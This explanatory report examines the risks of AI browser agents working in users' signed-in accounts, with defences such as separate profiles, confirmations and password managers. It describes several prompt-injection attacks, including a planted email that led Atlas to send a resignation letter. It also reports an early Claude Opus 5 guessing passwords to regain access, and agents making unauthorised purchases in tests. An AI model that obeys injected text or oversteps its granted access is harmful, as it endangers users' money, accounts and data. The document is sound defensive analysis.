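The formula assumes that every attack has the same chance of success and that attacks succeed or fail independently. Neither assumption held when Anthropic tested Opus 5 with extended reasoning on general computer tasks. The attacker had 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of attempts succeeded without safeguards. Under those assumptions, about nine scenarios would have had at least one success. Instead, all the successes came from a single scenario, where the attacker succeeded roughly 15 times in 200.

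An earlier Claude model shows the same pattern. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 system card that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Under the formula, an attacker facing no safeguards would have reached 78.6% after eight attempts.

The 55% therefore overstates the risk to a user whose agent keeps encountering attacks it can resist, and understates it when an attack exploits a weakness in the agent. In the one scenario where Opus 5 failed, about 7.5% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, ten independent attempts would give the attacker a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

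The number 1,000 also refers to attacks, not to pages or tasks. Every environment in Anthropic's browser test contained an attack, whereas most ordinary web pages contain none. Suppose, for illustration, that a user's agent meets four attacks of this quality in a year. At 0.08% each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.3%, which the user may reasonably ignore. If a million people use the agent in the same way, attacks would succeed against about 3,200 of them, so the vendor cannot ignore the risk.

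Those cases may also happen at the same time. Anthropic points out that an attacker can place one injection on a public page and compromise any agent that reads it. A weakness that many users share could stay hidden for months and then affect thousands of them in a day.

### What the session permits

The expected loss from an attack is its success rate multiplied by the loss if it succeeds, which depends on what the agent can reach in that session. Suppose a misled agent could cost the user at most $50 at the paper shop, which limits unusual orders, but up to $20,000 through a mailbox that gives access to other accounts. At a success rate of 0.08%, the expected loss per attack is at most 4 cents at the shop and $16 through the mailbox.

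Reducing the possible loss by a factor of ten lowers the expected loss as much as reducing an attack's success rate by the same factor. Limiting the possible loss also doesn't depend on how well the model handles a malicious page.

### Whether better models make the risk acceptable

The case for optimism is stronger than it was in 2025. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded in Anthropic's test with auto mode on. The test was also harsher than ordinary use in some ways, because testers could try each scenario repeatedly, while a real attacker usually doesn't know which agent will read the page and risks detection with every attempt. People already accept small risks of card fraud for convenience, and they might accept this risk too.

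A test with no successful attacks doesn't prove that the true success rate is zero. If the rate were 0.23%, 1,290 independent attempts would still all fail about one time in 20. Attempts within the same environment are unlikely to be independent, so the 129 environments may be the better sample. Counted that way, the test can't confidently rule out a weakness in about 2% of similar environments. Attackers will also keep looking for situations that the test did not include. Brave's retests of Comet and LayerX's retest of Claude both found that the vendor's first fix had failed.

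The optimistic result also depends on both safeguards being active, as The Decoder points out. It also notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

In the same article that reports an attack success rate of less than 0.08%, Anthropic strongly advises users not to let Claude in Chrome manage financial accounts, handle legal documents, process medical information or use work accounts with sensitive company data. The remaining risk may well be acceptable for an office-supplies account with a low spending limit, but the same rate is much less reassuring when the agent can open the user's main mailbox.

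### Mistakes without an attacker

Agents also misuse signed-in accounts when nobody is trying to mislead them. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* listed hard-to-reverse mistakes as a risk alongside prompt injection.

OpenAI has since measured such mistakes in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software. The tasks contained ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but an agent could complete each one safely. In the paper order, a similar problem would be a shop account with two saved addresses, one for the office and one for a closed branch.

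OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions telling the model when to stop and ask the user. Without the policy, the rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 6.8% for GPT-6 Astra. With the policy, which users get by default, the rates fell to 7.4% and 4.3%. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke errors, so ordinary orders should go wrong less often. Still, Astra's 4.3% rate shows that an agent can resist nearly all injections in one test and spend money without permission in another.

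The policy did not reduce Astra's rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it. This may be because an agent has to recognise a risky step before it can ask about it. A purchase usually ends with an obvious button, but an agent can disclose private information by attaching the wrong file or copying one line too many into a message.

An agent may also try to gain access it doesn't have. During an evaluation, an early version of Claude Opus 5 was accidentally signed out of a service, tried to get back in by guessing common passwords, and eventually found another way in that someone had left open. Anthropic describes such attempts as very rare and aimed at finishing the user's task. In a signed-in browser, an expired session therefore may not always stop the agent.

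## Logged-out modes, separate profiles and cloud browsers

If an agent starts without the user's cookies, the paper shop treats it as a new visitor. The agent can't order "the same paper as last time", because the shop shows past orders only to the account holder. If the user names the paper, the agent can still find it, compare prices at several shops and put a box in the basket. Some shops would let the agent check out as a guest, but the user would have to supply a card and an address. The user may find it simpler to open the agent's link in their own browser and order there.

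Many errands don't require an account. OpenAI suggests using ChatGPT's cloud browser to check restaurant availability, find flights or compare local stock, which an agent can usually do without signing in. It also suggests comparing plans in a utility account and updating records in accounting software, which require a sign-in.

A misled agent can't read the user's email or move money from their bank account if its browser isn't signed in to those accounts and it has no way to sign in. When Shapira and colleagues attacked an agent in a remote browser with none of the user's sessions, they could do little more than waste its time. Attackers can still interfere with the task itself. A fake review could steer the agent to a more expensive product, and a fake form could collect the delivery address that the user included in the task.

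An agent can also reach an account through a connected app, without using cookies. ChatGPT can combine its cloud browser with connected apps. In one of OpenAI's examples, it tracks a package using details from a connected email account and a tracking website. The cloud browser may not be signed in to the email account during that task, but the agent can still read the mail through the connection. A user who wants to keep the agent out of the mailbox has to disconnect the app as well.

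### Logged-out mode in ChatGPT Atlas

Atlas, the browser that OpenAI closed in August 2026, let the user decide whether the agent could use existing sessions. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the agent in logged-out mode used no pre-existing cookies and was not logged in to any account without the user's specific approval. Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* described the control as site-by-site.

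The agent couldn't use a stored password to get around this, because ChatGPT had no access to saved passwords or autofill data in agent mode, according to OpenAI's release notes for the browser, *ChatGPT Atlas*. By contrast, Do Browser gave Shapira and colleagues a Facebook password that the browser had filled in.

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that OpenAI staged on Atlas. An AI model trained to find prompt injections planted an email in a user's inbox, telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the resignation letter. A logged-out agent could not have opened the inbox, so the attack would have failed, but the user would have had to write the out-of-office reply themselves.

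For tasks that needed an account, OpenAI suggested limiting the agent to specific sites that the user signed in to during the task. Once the user approved a sign-in at the paper shop, the agent had an ordinary session there and could do anything the account allowed.

OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, recommended logged-in mode mainly for narrow tasks on very trusted sites, such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, called logged-out mode "a tried and tested pattern" and said he often has coding agents use websites in a browser without his sessions. He objected to logged-in mode because it leaves security decisions to users, which he considers an unfair burden on almost anyone. His objection is reasonable because Stuckey's advice requires users to guess before each task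 whether a site is likely to contain an injection, and even a trusted shop can publish a customer review that contains one.

### A separate profile for the agent

A browser profile has its own cookies, history, saved passwords and extensions, separate from those of other profiles on the same computer. The user chooses once which accounts to sign in to in a profile, rather than choosing for each task. Anthropic recommends running Claude in Chrome in a separate profile without access to sensitive accounts, such as banking, healthcare and government accounts. Email belongs on that list too, because an agent with access to the mailbox can reset passwords for other accounts.

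For the paper order, the user would create a new Chrome profile, install Claude's extension in it and sign in to the office-supplies shop with a password used only there. The new profile starts without the extensions in the user's main profile, so an attack like LayerX's, which used one extension to control another, would work only if the user had installed the malicious extension in the new profile too.

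Brave builds this separation into its agent feature. Its AI browsing runs in a profile whose cookies, logins and cached files are not shared with the regular profile, to limit the harm if an attacker manipulates the model. Brave first released the feature in its Nightly test build, where users had to switch it on.

Separate profiles accumulate signed-in accounts through ordinary use. Signing in to Chrome itself with a Google account also signs the profile in to Gmail and Google's other websites, so a user who does this during setup gives the agent access to their Gmail before its first task. For later tasks, the user signs in to a travel site, a supermarket and perhaps a work account, and those sessions remain after the tasks end. Importing cookies from another browser can add many signed-in accounts at once. OpenAI added profiles with separate cookies to Atlas in December 2025, and four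 weeks later it added a tool for importing cookies from Chrome.

A profile that holds only one account does not protect that account from malicious content inside it. If the user in OpenAI's demonstration had kept a profile only for email, the agent would still have sent the resignation letter, because the malicious message was in the same mailbox the agent could send from. Separation works best when the attack arrives outside the valuable account, as with the Reddit comment that directed Comet to Gmail.

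Some of what the agent sees is also stored outside the profile. Claude's screenshots become part of the conversation, and Anthropic saves side-panel conversations to the user's history, where the user can reopen them on other devices. Deleting the profile would remove its cookies but not those conversations.

### How a cloud browser fills up

A cloud browser starts out more separate from the user's accounts than a second profile does, because it runs on a different computer. It is also normally outside the user's home or office network, so it can't open a router's settings page or a company site restricted to that network.

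This changes when the user signs in through ChatGPT's sign-in form, because the cloud browser keeps the session for later tasks. Suppose the user signs in to webmail to find a tracking number, and the session lasts two weeks. If the user gives ChatGPT 30 more tasks in that time, each runs in a browser signed in to the mailbox, though perhaps none needs it. Site permissions might still keep the agent from opening the mail. Clearing the session right after the first task would cut the exposed tasks from 31 to one, but during that task the agent could still read and send anything the mailbox allowed.

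Companies that run many agents have a strong reason to keep sessions for longer. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rents out a cloud browser for other companies' agents. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now supports browser profiles* (2026) announced a feature that saves cookies and local storage, another place where websites keep data in the browser. After someone signs in once, later sessions that load the saved profile start out signed in. AWS says this cuts setup from minutes to tens of seconds for customers who run hundreds or thousands of sessions a day. At 1,000 sessions a day, cutting two minutes from each would save about 33 hours of browser time. But an attacker who misleads the agent in any one of those sessions can reach the account.

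An agent can also move out of an isolated browser. The browser in the ChatGPT desktop app has its own cookies, but OpenAI says ChatGPT may suggest switching to Chrome when the Chrome extension can use an existing session. A user who agrees avoids signing in again, but the agent then works in the browser that holds the user's other signed-in sessions.

### Ending a stored session

To end a session in ChatGPT's cloud browser, the user opens Settings, selects "Cloud browser" and then "Cookies" under "Browser data". The user can then clear the data for one site or all sites. The agent needs a new sign-in before it can use the account again. The desktop app has a similar control in its settings. In a separate Chrome profile, the user can sign out of each site or delete the whole profile.

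Deleting a cookie does not by itself end the session on the shop's server, so a copy of the cookie may work until the session expires there. Clicking "Sign out" on the shop's page sends the server a request to end the session. Many large sites also have a security page that lists active sessions, where the user can end the agent's session from their own browser. After a suspected attack, either option is better than only clearing cookies.

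A user who signed in through single sign-on also has to clear the identity provider's data. If they clear only the shop's data, the agent could press "Continue with Google" again and get back into the account.

### Ego-Lite's separate workspaces

A separate window does not always have separate cookies. Ego-Lite, a browser from the developer citrolabs, is designed for people and agents to use at the same time. Each agent works in a "task space" with its own tabs, which citrolabs calls an isolated browsing context. But *ego-browser*, citrolabs' instructions for agents, states that a task space "inherits the current user's login state by default".

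The isolation here is meant to stop the agent from switching tabs or moving the page while the user is working. The agent still shares the user's logins, which citrolabs presents as an advantage because agents can use signed-in sites immediately. If the user is signed in to their bank in an ordinary window, an agent in a task space named "order printer paper" can open the bank's site already signed in. Closing the task space closes the agent's tabs, but the login stays in the user's browser, so the next task space will have it too.

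Other products use similar names for real separation. The browser Wavebox also divides its windows into "Spaces", but its *Why has a new Space been created for me?* explains that each one has isolated cookies, so a user can stay signed in to a work Gmail account in one Space and a home account in another.

Users can check whether an agent has their session by signing in to a website in their normal window and then opening the same site in the agent's window. If the account appears without a new sign-in, the agent has the session, whatever the workspace is called.

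### What separation costs

The most obvious drawback is having to sign in repeatedly, and some users regard the separation that causes this as a fault. In *Grok Bot*, a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, manolito_nora complained that each agent in the Grok Bot feature had its own browser and needed its own login. A user with five agents would have to sign in to the same Google account five times and pass the second-factor check each time. A staff member replied that this was unintended, and that signing in through one bot should make the login available to every bot on the same computer. Another user added that the agent's browser was signing out of Google accounts every few hours.

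Giving all the agents one shared login, as these users want, would remove a useful boundary. While the logins are separate, an attacker who misleads an agent that only compares prices can't reach the mailbox that another agent uses. If the agents shared a login, the attacker could get in through whichever one was easiest to mislead. But constant sign-in requests are also risky, because a person who types a password several times a day is less likely to notice a fake login page.

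Cloud browsers add a risk that a local profile avoids, because the user's live sessions are on the provider's servers. Before Atlas closed, OpenAI warned its users not to share exported cookie or session files unless they trusted the recipient and understood what access the files gave. The same caution applies to a cloud browser, whose provider holds such data for every site the user has signed in to. A thief who broke into those servers might obtain many customers' sessions at once, while malware on a laptop usually exposes only that laptop's users. When Atlas launched, Axios also noted that governments could use the courts to seek the additional personal data it collected.

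A large provider probably protects its servers better than most people protect their laptops, and someone who uses an agent in their own Chrome already sends the provider the contents of many pages. The stored session is a greater risk than those pages because whoever holds it can act in the account. Some websites also block cloud browsers, so the user may accept this risk and still have to finish the task on their own computer.

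For the office-supplies shop, separation may require the user to sign in no more than once every few weeks. Keeping the mailbox out takes more work, because the user has to sign in for each errand that needs it and end the session afterwards, but that takes only a minute or two each time.

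## Handing control to the person for logins, payments and CAPTCHAs

An agent in a separate browser isn't signed in to the user's accounts. When a task requires an account, vendors generally want the user to take control of the browser and sign in, so that the model never handles the password.

### How a takeover works

OpenAI released Operator, a cloud agent, in January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the company trained it to ask the user to take over when a task required a login, payment details or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The user could also take control at any time.

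If Operator had been ordering the printer paper, it would have stopped at the shop's login page and asked the user to take over. The user would have typed the password into the page in the remote browser. Operator normally worked from screenshots, but it took none while the user was in control and did not collect what the user typed. After the user handed back control, Operator would have looked at the page again and continued the order.

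OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help article for Operator's successor (both products are now retired), says that when the user handed back control, the agent tried to continue from where it had stopped but sometimes had to restart its run or ask for another takeover. Screenshots also resumed at that point, so they could capture whatever was on the page the user left open. Sites usually hide a password as the user types it, but a half-finished payment form may still show a card number.

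Keeping passwords out of the screenshots also kept them out of OpenAI's records. The company stored the agent's screenshots until the user deleted the conversation, and could take another 90 days to remove them from its systems.

In Chrome, the user clicks "Take over task" on the tab where Gemini is working, completes the step, and clicks "Resume" or "Give back task" in the chat. Google warns that Gemini sometimes prompts the user to take over a step it could normally do itself.

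### ChatGPT's sign-in form

OpenAI did not let ChatGPT's current cloud browser sign in to websites at launch. On August 25, 2026, it added a sign-in form that appears in the conversation. ChatGPT passes on the details the user enters, so the user no longer has to steer the remote browser to the password field.

The agent pauses at a supported login page while a second model checks the sign-in request and the place where the password would go for signs of phishing. The user sees the site's address and a preview of the form, and can inspect the live page before typing anything. The username and password go directly to the remote browser. According to OpenAI, the agent's model does not see them and the company does not store them. The user may also have to enter a security code before the agent continues in the signed-in session.

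The second model addresses a weakness in ordinary takeovers. A malicious page could send the agent to a fake copy of the shop's login page, where the agent would ask the user to sign in. The user, who did not choose the address, might assume the agent had gone to the right place. Hiding the password from the agent would not help, because the attacker would receive it through the fake page. The second model's review can also be wrong, so the user still needs to read the address.

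The feature worked poorly when Voorhees tried it the day after launch (*Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, 2026). It did not work at all in Safari on a Mac. Some sites' security measures blocked the login, and on others ChatGPT asked for a manual takeover but the screen was frozen or the login panel never appeared. It worked better on an iPhone, where the login form appeared on a site with a simple username and password and the agent then answered questions about the account. This was one reviewer's experience, and OpenAI may have fixed some of the faults since.

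Voorhees also found that after signing in on the iPhone, he could use the same accounts through ChatGPT on his Mac without signing in again.

### What happens after the login

Having the person take over to enter the password protects it and shows the shop that someone who knew it was present at login. But the resulting session has the account's full rights, and the new form of takeover leaves the session's cookie in the cloud browser, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*.

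Having the person handle logins also doesn't protect accounts that are already signed in. In Brave's attack on Comet, the user had signed in to Gmail before the agent started, so the agent never reached a Gmail login page where it might have stopped. Password managers can fill in login details without showing them to the model, but the account is still signed in afterwards.

The user therefore needs some control over what the agent does after signing in. Vendors mostly provide this by having the agent ask again before taking an action that is costly or hard to undo.

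### Confirmations and watch mode in Operator

Before releasing Operator, OpenAI ran it without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled everyday tasks. It made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. The user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or potentially serious, and included an email to the wrong person, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a food delivery with the wrong item.

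OpenAI's main remedy was to have Operator ask the user before finishing such actions. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reproduces part of the agent's instructions. Operator had to ask before the final step of any task with outside effects, such as a purchase, a deletion or a message, but not before intermediate steps such as adding an item to a cart. For the paper order, it would have asked once, just before placing the order.

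Operator asked for confirmation 92% of the time, on average, across 607 test tasks that called for it. Four months later, OpenAI (2025) reported that a newer version asked 94% of the time, including for every financial transaction in the test.

OpenAI also estimated that its safeguards, mainly confirmations, had reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If confirmations accounted for the whole reduction and the agent asked before 92% of harmful actions, users would have to notice the problem in about 98% of those cases (0.90 / 0.92). If they noticed only half of the problems, confirmations would prevent 46% of the harm.

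Operator also had a watch mode for sites such as email and financial services, in which it paused when the user became inactive or left the page. This gave the user a chance to catch errors that a confirmation would miss, such as the agent opening the wrong message. Watch mode could not detect whether the user was reading the page or just had it open. OpenAI's instructions for the current cloud browser, whose tasks can run while the user is away, do not mention watch mode.

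### Payments, messages and deletions in three products

The table shows the rules that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic give for their current products.

| Action | ChatGPT's cloud browser | Gemini in Chrome | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final payment | Confirmation | The user takes over | Forbidden in the permissions guide; other Anthropic pages describe a confirmation |
| Sending a message | Confirmation if the action is hard to reverse or creates a commitment | Confirmation | Approval in manual mode; an automated check in automatic mode |
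| Permanent deletion | Confirmation if it is hard to reverse | Confirmation, as a change to the user's data | Explicit permission in every mode |
| Creating an account | Confirmation if it creates a commitment | The user takes over | Forbidden |

OpenAI's rule is general, so ChatGPT has to judge whether it covers a particular step. It covers bookings, which OpenAI gives as an example, but may not cover a routine reply to a colleague. Google names more actions, including submitting web forms and scheduling events, and leaves accepting terms of service to the user.

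Google makes some of its checks more predictable by having Chrome compare web addresses with a list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, and ask the user before the agent opens one (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). For purchases and messages, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or have the user complete the step. The list check works the same way every time for listed sites, but an agent can fail to recognise that it is about to make a purchase.

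Anthropic's documents conflict on whether Claude can make purchases. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists purchases among the actions Claude may not take in any mode. But *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes Claude asking before a purchase, and Anthropic's product page says purchases "wait for you". Users can expect to press the final button themselves, but they can't be sure that Claude is unable to press it.

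Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* once prohibited Claude from permanently deleting files or emails, but now allows it with the user's explicit permission.

### Approving a payment with a fingerprint

OpenAI introduced a stricter approval for some payments in November 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a way for an agent to pay without seeing the user's card details. The feature was first available to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States through dots, OpenAI's assistants for ongoing tasks. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reported on December 2 that OpenAI was extending the feature to Plus subscribers there.

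According to OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026), the user reviews the shop, the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with biometrics such as Face ID or Touch ID. Wallet gives the shop a substitute for the card number. The user still has to check the shop's confirmation, because approving the payment does not prove that the order went through.

If the agent had mistakenly entered ten boxes in the paper order, the Wallet screen would show that quantity and the price. A misled agent also can't supply a fingerprint by clicking a button on a web page. But the office-supplies shop has the user's card on file. If the agent chooses that card at checkout, the payment bypasses Wallet, and the user has only the agent's ordinary confirmation.

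### Claude's three approval modes

Claude in Chrome lets the user choose how often it asks for approval. In the newer side panel's manual mode, Claude asks before each action, and the user can allow that action once, allow all actions on the website, or deny the request. The older panel instead shows a plan listing the websites Claude intends to use and the steps it intends to take. Once the user approves the plan, Claude can follow it without asking about each step, though it still asks before sensitive actions such as downloading a file.

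In automatic mode, the default in the newer panel, a separate check reviews each action. If it blocks one, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude goes back to asking about every step. In skip mode, Claude doesn't pause for approval, and no automatic check reviews its actions. This is the mode LayerX forced the extension into, which Anthropic used to call "Act without asking".

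The guide also lists actions that need explicit permission in every mode. Besides permanent deletion, these include changing permission settings, granting authorisations and entering potentially sensitive information into a website. Hossen's misled agents granted an authorisation when they pressed "Approve access". Claude should ask the user before pressing such a button, provided it recognises what the button does.

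In manual mode, an agent reordering printer paper could prompt the user four times before the payment, once each to open the order history, choose "Buy again", check the basket and go to the checkout. Allowing all actions on the shop's site after the first prompt would remove most of the others and might save ten seconds. But that permission would also cover later visits to the address book, so the agent could change the delivery address next month without the user seeing it.

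### CAPTCHAs and unattended work

A CAPTCHA tests whether a visitor is a person or a program. The visitor may have to read distorted letters or pick out the pictures that contain a bus, and many newer versions also measure signals such as mouse movements. A CAPTCHA does not check who the visitor is or whether they own the account.

Vendors stop their agents from solving CAPTCHAs mainly as a matter of policy, since AI models can solve many of them. Anthropic prohibits Claude from bypassing CAPTCHAs. Sites use CAPTCHAs to keep automated visitors out. A vendor whose agents solved them would be overriding that choice, and more sites would probably block its agents in response.

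When a person solves a CAPTCHA for an agent, the site has checked that a person is present, but the agent makes the clicks that follow. In his trial, Voorhees took over the cloud browser to solve several CAPTCHA challenges on Apple's affiliate dashboard, and ChatGPT then collected and analysed the data he wanted. A site that is willing to admit automated visitors can instead recognise the cloud browser by its signed requests, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains.

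CAPTCHAs limit what an agent can do while the user is away. Suppose the user schedules an order for 2 a.m. and the shop shows a CAPTCHA a minute later. If the user doesn't check their phone until 7, the agent has waited almost five hours for someone to solve a puzzle that takes ten seconds, and the login may have expired. Sign-in pages and confirmations can cause the same delay.

A stored session removes some of these pauses, and broad approval removes others. An agent that stays signed in and rarely asks for approval is therefore the most convenient for unattended work, but it can also do the most damage before anyone notices if it is misled. Research on public pages avoids much of this problem because it often requires no login or consequential action.

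### Approval fatigue

Confirmations fail when people approve them without reading, a habit researchers call approval fatigue. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 people how they handled permission prompts before they took part in an experiment with agents. Only three read the prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" to make them go away. Choosing "Allow Once" every time was not necessarily safer, since people can click it without reading too.

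Sixteen people are too few to estimate how common this is, but the pattern also appears in a larger set of failures. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems caused by agents working with files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without approval, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt had not explained what the action would do. The reports show why users turn prompts off, but not how often automatic approval goes wrong, because the study included only incidents.

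Repeated approvals are poor evidence that a user trusts an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may keep approving actions because they are tired or under pressure to finish work. An agent trained to ask less often after many approvals could therefore act without the user's real consent. Several participants also described agents that stayed within the permissions they had been given but did more than the participants wanted.

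These studies mostly concern coding and file tools, whose prompts can be hard to understand. A shop's name and a price are easier to check than a line of code, so people may judge a browser agent's prompts better. But a browser prompt can also be vague, for example if Claude asks to click "Continue" without explaining what the button will do on that page. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that products tend to show the least information in the prompts people see most often.

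One remedy is to let people approve a range of actions at once. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system called ConLeash, which skips the prompt when an action falls within a boundary the user has already set. A user might allow the agent to send email only to addresses at their own company. Participants granted limited permissions like this 3.5 times as often with ConLeash as with ordinary prompts. For the paper shop, a suitable boundary might be one order of up to $50 to the saved address.

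### Automatic screening

To reduce approval fatigue, Anthropic lets software handle routine decisions. In automatic mode, the software compares an action, such as submitting a form or sending a message, with the user's original request and blocks it if the two don't match. Google uses a similar check in Chrome, which Parker describes as a separate model that receives a description of each proposed action but not the web page, so an attacker's text can't reach it directly. With either system, the user should see fewer prompts and can give more attention to each one.

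Whether this improves safety depends on both the software and the user. Let *m* be the share of harmful actions that a user would catch when approving every step. With screening, let *s* be the share of harmful actions that the software flags for the user, and *f* the share of those that the user then catches. Screening does better when:

*s* × *f* > *m*

Suppose a user who sees constant prompts catches 20% of harmful actions. If the software prompts the user only about actions it flags, and it flags 60% of the harmful ones, a user who catches half of those stops 30% of all harmful actions. A user who pays no more attention to rare prompts than to frequent ones stops only 12%. The benefit is larger when the software blocks harmful actions outright, because the user doesn't have to notice anything.

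Anthropic's browser tests suggest that screening catches most known prompt injections. Ordinary mistakes may be harder to flag, because an order for the wrong size of paper, for example, looks like a normal purchase.

Users also have doubts about letting the model decide when to ask them. In *Options, Not Clicks*, 14 of the 16 participants would use such a mode only for low-stakes tasks, and one would not use it at all. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticises commercial agents for often making users choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they can barely control.

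Anthropic similarly advises users of its default automatic mode to stay close and consider switching to manual approval for work involving money, messages sent in their name or important files. A user could leave automatic mode on while Claude finds the paper, then switch to manual before the checkout. But the user has to remember to switch, since the side panel keeps the last mode they chose.

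## Signing in with password managers, passkeys and second factors

When the printer-paper agent reaches the shop's login page, a password manager, which stores logins and fills them into web pages, can enter the password so the user doesn't have to type it into the agent's browser. If the shop accepts passkeys, the user can unlock one instead.

### What each sign-in method assumes

A website checks whether a password is correct, not who entered it, so an agent that knows the password can sign in as easily as the owner. Anyone who later finds the password in the agent's conversation can sign in too.

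A one-time code shows that the person signing in controls a particular phone or mailbox, or has an app that generates codes from a secret shared with the site. Each code works once and expires quickly. This method depends on only the account holder being able to read the code. Even then, an attacker can trick the user into typing the code on a fake page and immediately use it on the real one.

A passkey protects against fake pages. When the user creates one, their device or password manager generates a pair of cryptographic keys, gives the public key to the site and keeps the private key. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the standard behind passkeys, describes a sign-in in roughly these steps:

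1. The site sends a challenge, which is a new random value.
2. The browser adds the address of the page that is asking.
3. The user sees which site is asking and unlocks the passkey, for example with a fingerprint or a PIN.
4. The device signs the challenge and the address with the private key.
5. The site checks the signature with the public key and signs the user in.

For the paper shop, the browser's part of the signed data might look like this:

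```
{
  "type": "webauthn.get",
  "challenge": "b7xQ2mPzR8sLw0eN5tYcVg",
  "origin": "https://shop.example",
  "crossOrigin": false
}
```

An attacker can't reuse an old signature because the challenge changes each time. A fake shop can't get a valid one either, because the browser lets only the real shop's pages use its passkey.

The third step assumes that a person is present. W3C calls this step an authorization gesture and defines it as a physical interaction between the user and the device or program that holds the key. A site can ask for proof of who is there, such as a fingerprint, or accept a simple touch.

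### 1Password for Claude

In July 2026, the password manager 1Password introduced a way for Claude to sign in without seeing the user's passwords (Mitchell, *1Password launches Claude browser login for AI agents*, 2026). It works only on Macs and requires the desktop apps and browser extensions for both 1Password and Claude.

The user first pairs the two desktop apps. 1Password checks the program's digital signature to confirm that it comes from Anthropic, and the user approves the connection. The paper order would then follow the steps that 1Password sets out in its security guide:

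1. Claude reaches the shop's login page and asks 1Password for a login for `shop.example`. It can add a short reason, such as "reorder printer paper".
2. The 1Password desktop app shows the user the request and a matching login. The user approves it, chooses a different login or refuses.
3. The app sends the approved login through an encrypted channel to 1Password's browser extension.
4. Claude stops reading the page. The extension checks that the page matches the website saved with the login, fills in the username and password, and submits the form.
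5. Once the extension confirms that the browser has submitted the form, Claude starts reading again. It learns that the step succeeded, but the password has gone from the page.

If the submission fails, the extension clears the form before Claude looks at it. The extension can also fill in one-time codes that 1Password generates. Claude can see the title, username and website of a login the user has approved, but the password and codes never enter Claude's context or pass through Anthropic's servers.

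A misled agent can't give away a password it has never seen. Do Browser leaked an autofilled Facebook password, but Claude doesn't read the page while 1Password fills the form. If an attacker sends Claude to a fake shop, the website check stops the extension from filling in the real shop's password, even if the user approves the request.

The user can accidentally remove that protection. When 1Password doesn't suggest the right login, its setup guide recommends updating the saved web address to match the sign-in page. If the page is fake, following this advice would make 1Password suggest the login there.

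The extension also has an Agentic Mode, which hides 1Password's buttons and suggestions on pages the agent controls. Otherwise, a misled agent could try to click a suggestion and fill in a login the user hadn't approved. The mode starts even if the user hasn't connected 1Password to Claude, and it works with some other agents, according to The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords*. The mode can be inconvenient. The security guide describes it as limited to the agent's tab, but the setup guide tells users to close Claude's tab group if they want 1Password to fill in logins on other sites.

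The approval prompt can also reveal that an agent is doing something the user didn't intend. If a malicious review sent the paper agent to the user's bank, the prompt would show a request for the bank login, and the user would have good reason to refuse. *Making 1Password accessible to coding agents*, a developer's post about a tool for approving agents' use of secrets, notes that such a request is sometimes the first sign of a problem like this. The post argues that a fingerprint prompt alone gives too little context.

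When the agent asks for a login, 1Password for Claude shows the user a reason written by the agent. A misled agent could mistakenly write that it needs the bank login to "verify the delivery". 1Password treats the reason as an unverified claim, so the user has to decide whether to believe it. 1Password displays the reason as plain text so that the agent can't use it to imitate another part of the prompt.

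1Password accepts several remaining risks. Malware already running on the Mac could interfere with the process. A compromised Claude app could send false requests, though each would still need the user's approval. A malicious script on the shop's real login page could read the password whether the extension or the user enters it. After the sign-in, only Anthropic's safeguards govern what Claude does in the account.

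### 1Password for Agents

On October 22, 2026, 1Password announced a broader service for agents from several companies. McNeal reported in *1Password's new solution mitigates the security risks of AI agent account access* (2026) that the service would start with Grok Bot and Meta's Muse, with Claude Duet among those to follow. 1Password's (2026) list of partners also includes OpenAI's ChatGPT Work and dots.

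An agent at a login page identifies itself to 1Password with its own digital key and requests the login it needs. The user approves the request on their own device, and 1Password fills in the form without giving the password to the agent. 1Password can also save the login for a new account in the user's vault, the encrypted store where it keeps passwords.

1Password for Claude requires a new approval prompt for each new agent session. The rules for the wider service are looser, and how often approval is needed may vary between agents, according to the 1Password product page. A user who connects two agents therefore can't assume that both will require approval before every sign-in.

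1Password's product chief, Aashish Tripathi, said at the launch that an agent should do its job "without getting permanent access to everything behind the account". Keeping the password from the agent prevents it from signing in again later without permission. But it doesn't limit the agent's access during the session, and 1Password acknowledges on its product page that the agent may see information or take actions anywhere in the signed-in account.

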